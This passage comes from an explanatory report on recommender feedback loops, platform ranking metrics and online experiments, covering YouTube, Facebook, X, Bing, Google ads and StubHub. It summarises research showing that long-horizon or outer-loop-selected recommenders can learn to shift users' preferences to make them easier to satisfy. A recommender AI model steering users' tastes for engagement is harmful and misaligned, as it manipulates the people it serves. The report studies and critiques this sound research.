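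The basic theory leaves out people's memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic setup, the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If the film service switched off its forecasts, comedy viewing would go straight back to 70%. Real users who have spent a year watching comedies might not go back, so the example understates how long the change could last. Later versions of the theory add memory. The theory is also about prediction error, so it doesn't address whether watching more comedies is bad for anyone.

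### Systems that plan ahead

A system has a stronger incentive to change its users when it optimises over a long period. Suppose a recommender serves a woman with mixed tastes and holds her interest in 60% of sessions. It could instead push one topic for ten sessions and hold her interest in only 50% of them. This would narrow her tastes, and the recommender would then hold her interest in 80% of later sessions.

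Over ten sessions, serving her mixed tastes gives 6 successes and pushing the topic gives 5. Over fifty sessions, serving her mixed tastes gives 30 and pushing the topic gives 37. The two strategies break even at fifteen sessions, so a system that scores each session separately has no incentive to push the topic, but one that plans fifty sessions ahead has one. No one has to instruct the system to manipulate her, because its reward adds up future engagement and its actions can change her tastes.

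Developers usually build a system like this with reinforcement learning, adding up the reward over many interactions. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn that such recommenders can manipulate preferences unintentionally, citing work by Carroll and colleagues.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users whose preferences changed with the content they saw. The researchers trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users would respond to a new recommender, then used this model to train recommenders for long-term engagement. These recommenders had an incentive to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and in the simulations they did so.

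It's hard to say which changes in preference are bad, since people's tastes also change without manipulation, and someone who has come to love opera may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues penalised recommenders for shifting preferences away from a baseline that the designer considers safe, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference. In the simulations, this avoided the manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. However, the method depends heavily on the designer's choice of baseline.

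A system that looks only one step ahead may still have this problem. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test in which a learning program repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first gives a higher reward now, and the second gives a lower reward now but improves the next round. The program's objective covers only the present round, so it should always choose the first. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several copies of the program and kept only the settings of those that did best. Some programs began to choose the second action. Their objective still covered only the present round, but copies that happened to improve their own later rounds scored better, so the outer loop kept their settings.

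They also found this in a toy recommender, where a strong outer loop raised performance partly by changing the simulated users. One remedy that worked in their tests was to keep moving the copies between environments, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had caused.

Planning ahead can also be good for users. Dean and colleagues give a small example in which watch time is the quality of a video multiplied by the viewer's attention span. The attention span halves with each video, and the quality of the video just watched is then added to it. A poor video therefore shortens the time people spend on the next one. A system that optimised only for the current video would ignore this effect, while one that planned ahead would be rewarded for keeping quality up. Whether planning ahead helps users depends on what makes them easier to engage later, which is better videos in this example but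 narrower tastes in the example of the woman with mixed tastes.

For now, explicit planning poses limited practical risk because it is rarely used. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and that few companies use them in production. The results from Carroll, Krueger and their colleagues come from simulations, which show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can follow it, but not that any recommender now in use does so. The outer loop in Krueger's test is harder to dismiss, because companies have been running something similar for years.

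### Thirty small launches

A company that ships only the versions that raise a metric is also keeping the copies that score best.

Suppose angry posts make up 10% of a feed, and each of thirty launches raises their share by 2% in relative terms. The first launch raises the share to 10.2%. After all thirty, it is 10% × 1.02³⁰, or 18.1%, a relative increase of 81%.

A single test could easily miss this increase. Suppose the share of angry posts varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each test has 5,000 people in each group. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the groups, larger than the 0.2 points that the first launch adds. About one in ten tests of the first launch would detect the increase at the usual significance level, rising to about one in five for the last launch. The total increase of eight points would be unmistakable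 in a comparison with users still on the original version, which is why some companies keep such users as a holdout group.

Large platforms can run tests on millions of people, which would detect a 0.2-point rise in the share of angry posts if the team thought to measure it. Even then, a manager who sees that a launch increases comments by 1% and angry posts from 10.0% to 10.2% will probably approve it. The next manager will see a rise from 10.2% to 10.4% and can approve that launch for the same reason.

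The side effects must also point in the same direction. If each launch were equally likely to raise or lower the share of angry posts by 2%, most of the changes would cancel, and after thirty launches the share would typically be about a tenth above or below where it started. The changes line up if the content in question raises the metric. If angry posts attract comments and the company ships whatever raises comments, versions with slightly more anger will be shipped slightly more often. This can happen even if the engineers were working on notifications, video previews and friend suggestions and never considered anger.

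The 81% is a calculated figure that assumes every effect lasts and later launches work as well as earlier ones, so a real total could be smaller. Ten launches that all promote the same kind of post may compete for the same slots, and some users will leave or start hiding the posts. The calculation still shows that reviewing each launch on its own can't rule out a large total, even if every reviewer does the job properly.

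### Do the loops narrow what people consume?

The cooking example suggests that feedback loops leave each person with less variety. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated effect in a simulation based on real records, which after filtering covered 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. The researchers simulated two years of choices with eight different recommenders, retraining each one every month on the simulated users' choices.

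They varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of it goes to one item.

At the end of the two years, listeners who followed recommendations more often had spread their listening more evenly than the others. For shoppers, this effect was mild and varied between recommenders, but as a group they converged on popular products. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases combined was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between shoppers' purchase histories more than doubled. Researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for this combination, in which each person may consume a wider range while people's ranges become more alike.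 Concentration changed much less in the music data.

Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain in individual variety is illusory, because variety fell steadily over the two years however often people followed recommendations. This conclusion seems too strong. Variety also fell among simulated people who never followed a recommendation, so the decline can't be evidence against recommendations. The decline may come from how the simulation represents independent choice, since 40% of the items a simulated person considers come from their own history and another 40% from what is popular overall. Comparing people at the same date who follow the recommender to different degrees isolates its effect, and that comparison favours the recommender, at least for music.

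Their measure can also err in the opposite direction, because the Gini coefficient for a person covers only items that the person has already consumed. It improves if a listener divides her time more evenly between the same few artists. Barlacchi and colleagues found that this happened under one of the music recommenders, whose listeners discovered little new music.

Experiments with real users have also been inconclusive. In the studies that Barlacchi and colleagues review, some recommenders reduced the variety of what people listened to, while others increased the variety of each person's choices but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. Consumption may therefore narrow over time, depending on the recommender and the catalogue, but the existence of a feedback loop isn't enough to show that it will.

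### A loop on a live platform

Most of the evidence on feedback loops comes from mathematics and simulations because outsiders can't retrain a platform's recommender. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues is valuable because it took place on a live platform, a Chinese one with over 400 million daily users. The researchers followed 200,000 users for two months after a one-week campaign in 2022.

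The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but raised it, even though it changed the feed very little. The platform boosted the reminders only until a user had received one, so it altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treatment group. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

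The feeds also changed after the boost ended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the recommendations was 3.9% higher in relative terms than in the control group, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher. Videos about books fell by 2.4% and videos about cars by 1.8%. In general, a category gained more if people who liked celebrity videos had also tended to see it before the experiment. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same.

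Luo and colleagues think celebrity videos had been caught in the same trap as gardening in the unlucky trial, and that the campaign acted as exploration, which let the system learn of an interest it had missed. Celebrity recommendations increased most, in relative terms, among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them. This fits the explanation, since the system would have had some evidence of these users' interest but not enough to act on.

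If this is right, the experiment is evidence that learning from logs doesn't always make a system worse. The feedback loop corrected an error, and users became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. But the better-matched recommendations also kept people up later. A feedback loop can therefore help a system model its users more accurately and still move its behaviour away from what the company intended.

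The rise in use is well established because the platform assigned users at random. The explanation is less certain because Luo and colleagues could not look inside the recommender or switch off its learning for some users, so they inferred the learning from the pattern of changes. Some of the numbers also fit this explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than gaming. And if the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use would have nearly doubled that week, which is a lot to attribute to one video of under thirty seconds.

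Some people may simply have got into the habit of staying up. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so more late-night viewing could change the mix of videos even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across 38 categories, and habit alone doesn't easily explain why the gains followed the link with celebrity content. An experiment could distinguish habit from learning by freezing the recommender for half of the people who receive the campaign. If their late-night use also stayed high, learning would not be the main cause.

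Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is further evidence from a live system that a recommender can change its own future inputs, in this case through the accounts that people kept following. But neither experiment shows a system gaining from making users more predictable, and neither measured the effects of a long series of launches.

Luo and colleagues also point to a problem with experiments on any system that learns from all its users together. When people in the treatment group responded to the celebrity videos, their clicks trained parts of the recommender that also served the control group. This could have shifted both groups' feeds in the same direction, making the measured difference too small. The effect was probably modest here, because only a tenth of users received the treatment. But no test, however large or long, can detect a change that reaches both groups equally.

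## What happened when social platforms changed what their feeds optimise?

Platforms sometimes change a feed's target deliberately, whereas nobody planned the loops described so far. The users and the available posts stay much the same at first, so early shifts in the feed are probably due to the new metric. YouTube, Facebook and X have each made changes that outsiders can partly reconstruct from company statements, leaked documents and published code. These records show fairly well how the content changed. The best evidence on how the changes affected readers comes from randomised experiments, and researchers still disagree about what those show.

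### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube optimised its recommender for views. Business Insider reports that engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and that the surge in views at first felt like a success. But a click shows only that the title and thumbnail attracted the viewer. When Cristos Goodrow's search and recommendation team studied what viewers did next, it began to see the growth as a problem, because people were starting videos and then abandoning them.

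In *YouTube Now*, a 2012 post for video creators, YouTube explained that it had switched to optimising for watch time. The new target was the time a viewer would spend on the whole site, including on later videos, so a short clip could still do well if it led viewers to watch others. Creators who misread the change made either shorter videos, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, or longer ones, to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire.

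YouTube's views fell by 20% immediately after the change, according to company statements quoted in *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a guide from OutlierKit, which sells tools to creators. Total watch time rose immediately and kept rising. Either number could have seemed a reasonable measure of how much people liked YouTube, yet the same change moved them in opposite directions. Some of the drop in views may have come from people watching videos for longer and having less time to click on new ones, so it doesn't show that a fifth of the old views were worthless.

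YouTube took the extra watch time as a sign that viewers were happier. But sessions can also lengthen because the content is harder to stop watching, as in the two-selves model, and YouTube later added measures that could in principle be used to distinguish the two causes. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it gauged from viewer surveys, sharing, likes and dislikes. In 2021 Goodrow said that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommender after responsibility. He added that people are generally, but not always, more satisfied when they have watched more of a video (Tubefilter, 2021).

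YouTube's surveys ask viewers to rate a video out of five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watch time". Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have responded. These predictions make up for the shortage of survey data that had led its researchers to train on completed watches. But the model presumably relies largely on behaviour, so for most viewers "satisfaction" is estimated from the kind of evidence that the surveys were supposed to correct.

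YouTube still counts watch time, alongside satisfaction. PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change* describes the current system as looking for satisfaction in continued engagement. Nearly all of this history comes from YouTube. It shows that the target changed and that viewing changed with it, but it includes no independent test of whether people now regret less of what they watch.

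### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people's well-being, and predicted that users would spend less time on Facebook. Employees also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported both motives from internal documents.

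Facebook called the new metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It used these points to measure the success of the change. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives similar values for the ranking itself, with 15 to 30 points for a comment depending on its length.

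Facebook based this metric partly on what people said they valued. According to KVIA, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they valued giving and receiving, and learned that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. The metric still worked poorly for public posts, where a comment worth thirty points could be an insult.

That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are ...". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant and the shares had no text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, roughly what half a million likes would have earned. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals got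 little attention.

#### What moved

Facebook got some of the results it wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy and meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told data scientists that their feeds had got worse.

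Publishers lost traffic, some much more than others. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart.

The people writing posts also adapted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

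None of these accounts is worth much alone, because a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone and BuzzFeed wanted its traffic back. Together they are more convincing because they came from several countries and because Facebook's data scientists, who had no such motive, also concluded that the heavy weighting of reshares amplified angry voices. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues in the fifteen months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This is much weaker evidence, because that period began before the ranking change and in the middle of a national crisis.

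#### What Facebook did next

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted. Colleagues later concentrated on "downstream MSI", a component that promoted a post if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. The tests are better evidence than the parties' complaints because Facebook changed one component and observed the effect on content.

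The integrity team then asked to extend the change. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. This condition made the fix very hard to approve because MSI counted comments and reshares, so a change that prevented quarrels would tend to lower it even if users were better off.

In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, according to leaked documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). An employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A separate 2019 report, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that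 angry reactions dominated many pages and that Fox News drew nearly twice as many of them as any other page.

By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, and an angry reaction was worth zero. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that the cut had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook had spent three years promoting angry posts for very little benefit. It also means that not every fix involves the trade-off Zuckerberg worried about, and only a test can show which ones do.

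The 2018 points are out of date, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, doesn't publish the current weights. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Further changes made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). In January 2025 Meta partly reversed course and said it would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views.

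### X's published weights

In 2023, X, then still Twitter, became the first major platform to release its ranking formula. The formula gave replies far more weight than likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a predicted like and 13.5 for a predicted reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

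X has since replaced the system behind the formula. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* describes a January 2026 release in which a model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's AI company, predicts a user's reactions from the last 128 posts the user engaged with. X still multiplies the predictions by weights. It published the working values on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The latest values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of a language model. The thread is his reading of the code as it stood around the start of December 2026, not a statement by X.

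Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change the order of posts, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The figures in brackets are the weights converted to an equivalent number of likes.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | About December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 (27) | 5 (10) | no figure |
| Copying the link | no figure | 20 (40) | 20 (28) |
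| "Not interested" | −74 (−148) | −43.2 (−86) | −55.72 (−79) |
| Report | −369 (−738) | −234 (−468) | −234 (−331) |

(The 2023 figure for "not interested" is a general weight for negative feedback.)

Replies lost most of their advantage over likes in X's ranking between 2023 and August 2026. Epstein and colleagues' results support a change in this direction, since likes followed users' stated values and replies did not. The penalty for "not interested" is harsher in December than in August relative to the weight for copying a link, but slightly milder relative to the weight for a like, because X raised that weight as well.

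After the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times as likely to like a post as to report it. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

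X has also had to respond to authors who tailor their posts to its ranking formula. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to its documentation, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards that post's ranking. Mick also found an unused rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, a pattern X calls "negativity".

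#### What the code reveals

The published code lets outsiders see what X rewards and date each change. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan welcomed the absence of dwell time (pausing over a post) from the 2023 formula, because people pause over trashy posts that they would never choose to share. X's current model, however, predicts long viewing, and Mick reports a small bonus for staying ten seconds or more after a click.

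The formula's effects are much harder to see. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan points out that the posts' reach could have risen by less or more than that, and that only Twitter could find out, by running an A/B test. Much of the system's behaviour also comes from the trained model and the data behind it. X now publishes the code that trains its ranking model, but outsiders can only run it on synthetic data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that any political bias would now be in the trained model, so reading the code cannot reveal it.

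X also withholds the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, so that spammers can't evade them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. One switch for the reply labels is missing from the public code, so Mick can only guess that the labels are in use.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Outside researchers reviewed the August code before its release, but reading the code doesn't show what runs on X's servers. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties verify that the running system matches the public version.

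The code does not show what happened to the feed when the weights changed. The main independent studies of X's ranking, including the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, used feeds from 2023 and 2024, so their findings describe a system that X has since replaced.

### Company targets in court documents

A ranking formula also doesn't show what targets managers set for their teams. Lawsuits over harm to young users have revealed some of these targets, mostly Meta's. Instagram had a goal of 40 minutes of daily use per user in 2023 and planned to raise it by 15%, to 46 minutes, by 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, which takes the figures from another outlet's account of court filings. The figures don't show which product changes, if any, the goal produced.

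At a trial in Los Angeles that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube, the plaintiff's lawyers presented internal messages as evidence that Meta had courted children. According to one, to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". According to another memo, Instagram's 11-year-old users were four times as likely as people on rival apps to keep coming back, although the minimum age was 13. An internal review in 2015 counted four million users below that age.

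The plaintiff claims that Meta deliberately pursued children under 13. A 2017 message saying that staff were "going after" them supports the claim, but the short quotation doesn't show who wrote it or what they were responding to. Her lawyers also chose which messages the jury saw, and an employee's remark is not always company policy. If the reports quote it correctly, the memo on 11-year-olds does establish that someone at Meta measured retention among children whom the rules excluded. Meta and Google disagree with the verdict and plan to appeal.

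### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

The largest experiments on how ranked feeds affect people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users and followed them for three months. The Instagram sample had 21,373 people, and the Facebook sample was similar in size.

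People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and were less active. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, summarises how the content they saw changed: less of it was uncivil, but more was political and more came from untrustworthy sources. A platform that switched off its ranking would therefore not get a cleaner feed in every respect. These effects on content and use are well established, because the researchers who ran the experiment assigned people at random and measured what appeared on their screens.

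The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation or other political attitudes. The experiment supports the conclusion that switching the algorithm off for some existing users for three months does not detectably change their politics. Defenders of the platforms took the result as evidence that the algorithm does not divide people, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

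Everyone in the Facebook experiment had already been using a ranked feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the ranked feed on moved people's political views to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* notes that this was partly because people kept the accounts they had followed while the ranked feed was on. If Facebook works similarly, an experiment that only switches the algorithm off could miss an effect that happened years earlier. The X experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction.

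Milli and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not change publishers' incentives. Moving a small share of Americans to a chronological feed would have given the Polish party no reason to write kinder posts. Participants therefore still saw posts written for the ranked feed, but in a different order. If ranking mainly influences politics by changing what people write, as the MSI documents suggest, an experiment that changes individual readers' feeds will miss most of the effect, however large the sample.

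The comparison group is also in dispute. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, and they found that misinformation in ordinary feeds fell while these were in force. The ranked feed in the experiment may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual. This could partly explain why the chronological feed showed more content from untrustworthy sources, and it makes the result a poor guide to ranking when no such measures are in force. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of effect on attitudes, since the two feeds still differed a great deal.

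*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a more recent experiment that reordered X users' feeds during the 2024 election campaign, so that some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party and others saw more. Seeing fewer lowered anger by about five points and sadness by nearly four, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. These effects were gone by the end of the experiment. Feelings towards the other party also shifted, by about two points on a hundred-point scale, which the 2020 experiments had not found. One possible reason is that a chronological feed changes many things at once, including some that may cancel out, whereas this experiment changed only how many hostile posts people saw.

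The researchers found no measurable effect on engagement. But people who saw less hostility reshared 0.46% of posts and liked 4.15%, compared with 0.74% and 4.96% in the control group, while people who saw more hostility had higher rates of both than the control group. Any of these four differences could be due to chance in a sample this small, but they all point towards hostile posts earning more engagement. A platform considering the same change could settle the question with an ordinary A/B test on a few million users.

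## What changes when the metric is a sale or an ad click?

Likes and watch time bring in money only indirectly. Shops and advertisers can instead train and test their systems on conversions, such as purchases, and search engines can use ad clicks. Purchases can still be a poor target, even though people usually think harder about spending $200 than about letting another video play. People sometimes buy things because the product has become worse or less clear, and companies often can't tell whether their system caused a sale.

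### Rare, late and wrongly credited

Purchases are much rarer than visits, so they take longer to learn from. The A/B test in the earlier example, with 100,000 people in each group, was large enough to detect a 1.5% rise in return visits. If only 1% of people buy something, the same relative increase means 1,015 buyers instead of 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. A shop would need about 6.6 million people in each group to be equally sure. Most shops don't have that many customers, so they may use a more common action, such as putting an item in the basket, as a proxy for the sale.

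Purchases also come late. A customer may see a coat on Monday, buy it on Friday and send it back three weeks later, after a two-week test has counted the sale as a success.

Working out which sales to credit to an ad is a harder problem. Suppose a shop can afford to advertise to 1,000 people. Model A picks the 1,000 people most likely to buy, and model B picks the 1,000 whom an ad is most likely to persuade.

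| | Model A: likely buyers | Model B: persuadable buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 21% | 6% |
| Sales credited to the ads | 210 | 60 |
| Sales the ads caused | 10 | 40 |
| Total sales to both groups | 230 | 260 |

Model A is credited with more than three times as many sales as model B but causes a quarter as many. If each ad costs $1 and each sale earns $30 before advertising, A seems to make $5,300 but loses $700, while B makes $200. If a shop used the credited sales as training labels, it would get a model that was even better at finding people who were about to buy anyway. To count the sales caused by the ads, the shop would have to withhold the ads from a random part of each group.

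Companies don't reliably correct this mistake, even when they have good evidence. Many pay for an ad that appears when someone searches for the company's own name, although that person was probably going to its website anyway. Rao and Simonov estimate that after eBay ran a large experiment on search advertising, about 11% of firms in a similar position (with no rival advertising on their name) stopped buying these ads. The firms did not start experimenting more themselves. Most had made sharp changes to their advertising that would have let them estimate its effect, but firms whose ads worked well were no more likely to keep advertising than firms whose ads did not. Rao and Simonov discuss a principal-agent problem as a possible reason, in which the employee who makes the decision has different interests from the firm. For example, a manager who gets credit for 210 sales has little reason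 to find out that the ads caused only ten of them.

### A search bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked good next to the ordinary results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so a team that judged the experiment by these goals would have wanted to keep the bug.

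Kohavi and colleagues show what had gone wrong by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A search company wants more users and more sessions, because satisfied people come back. It should usually want fewer queries per session, provided that people find their answer and don't give up. Suppose someone has ten Bing sessions a month and makes two queries in each. If worse results raise this to 2.4 queries per session but cut the number of sessions to nine, the monthly total still rises from 20 queries to 21.6. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments.

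They argue that users would eventually have moved to a competitor, as shoppers do when a store raises its prices. This is plausible, but they report no measurement of it.

Revenue can also rise without the product getting worse, so revenue alone could not have distinguished the bug from a harmless change. In another Bing experiment, which changed how ads displayed their titles, an automatic alert warned within hours that revenue was suspiciously high. Kohavi explains in the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that the increase was real. It came to 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the change did not significantly hurt the main measures of user experience.

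### How Google measured the cost of too many ads

Google has measured the kind of delayed harm that Kohavi and colleagues could only argue exists. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, which researchers call ads blindness, and people who see good ones become more attentive to them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of changing the page.

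An ordinary A/B test can't separate the two, however long it runs. Suppose a page with more ads gets 10% more ad clicks in the first week and only 2% more in the twelfth. Users may have learned to ignore the ads, but the season or another update to the search engine could also have changed how well the new page works. Learning effects are often much smaller than the immediate ones, and the Google team found it basically impossible to correct for the other changes with statistics. They changed the experiment instead:

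1. Before the test, both groups see the old page. This checks that the groups really are alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees the new page and the other continues with the old one. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser, and each cookie stays in the same group throughout.
3. Every day, Google also shows the new page to a fresh random sample of people who almost always see the old one.
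4. After the test, both original groups see the old page again.

On any day during the test, the long-term group and the fresh sample see the same page. They differ only in what they are used to, so a gap between them must come from learning. Here is how the twelfth week might look:

| Group | Page they are used to | Page they see today | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old | 10.0 |
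| Long-term | New | New | 10.2 |
| Fresh sample | Old | New | 11.0 |

The new page still gets 10% more clicks from people who aren't used to it, as it did in the first week. The long-term group clicks about 7% less than the fresh sample because its members have learned to ignore ads. When everyone goes back to the old page, the long-term group should make about 9.3 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 10 in the control group. Google can use that final comparison to confirm the result, but it needs the daily samples to track the learning as it happens.

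In ten real tests of ad load and ranking, users' willingness to click changed smoothly and then levelled off at a new level. This willingness depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, including the pages the ads led to. People who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could bias the results. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that ad quality would be unlikely to predict such a bias so well, and say they ran other checks too. The design measures only how people respond to ads, so it may miss people who are annoyed enough to stop using the search engine.

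Google used the results to build models that predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. The abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) is a little more cautious about other websites, suggesting that showing fewer ads could have a neutral or positive long-term effect on business. This is all Google's own account, but a company would be unlikely to give up immediate ad clicks on weak evidence.

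### What happened when StubHub hid its fees

StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, charges buyers a fee of about 15%. In August 2015, every price it displayed included the fee. It then ran an experiment in which a random half of several million American visitors saw the fee only at checkout, a practice called drip pricing. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

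| Outcome | Effect of hiding the fee until checkout |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor over ten days | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |
| Chance that a buyer stopped using StubHub within a year | −3.3% |

Among people who opened an event page, 28% of those with hidden fees selected a ticket, compared with 24% of those who saw the full price. At checkout, 19% of the hidden-fee group bought, compared with 33% of the full-price group. The fee evidently put many people off when it appeared, but so many more had reached the checkout that sales still rose. Buyers in the hidden-fee group also chose more expensive tickets, often nearer the stage. They got something for the extra money, but they might not have spent it if they had seen the full price from the start.

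The randomisation had two small faults, which put too many people in the hidden-fee group. Blake and colleagues excluded the affected users and say that including them would not change the main results. In an earlier experiment, in 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games. People were also less likely to buy tickets for those games, by about 12%, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

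Hiding the fee raised revenue by 22% among new visitors and by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times, so experience with the website gave only limited protection. After StubHub switched the whole site to hidden fees on 1 September, buyers who had already had hidden fees for ten days spent about as much as buyers who were new to them. The first group did not seem to have learned to expect the fee.

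The last row of the table is weak evidence that customers don't punish a company that hides its prices. The researchers could follow only people who had bought something, which leaves out those who saw the fee, gave up and never came back. Among people who had been logged in before the experiment, whether or not they then bought anything, the two groups were about equally likely to return. Both groups also had hidden fees for the rest of the year, so this comparison shows the effect of ten extra days of hidden fees and can't show what years of them do to a company's reputation.

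### When long-term revenue corrects the problem

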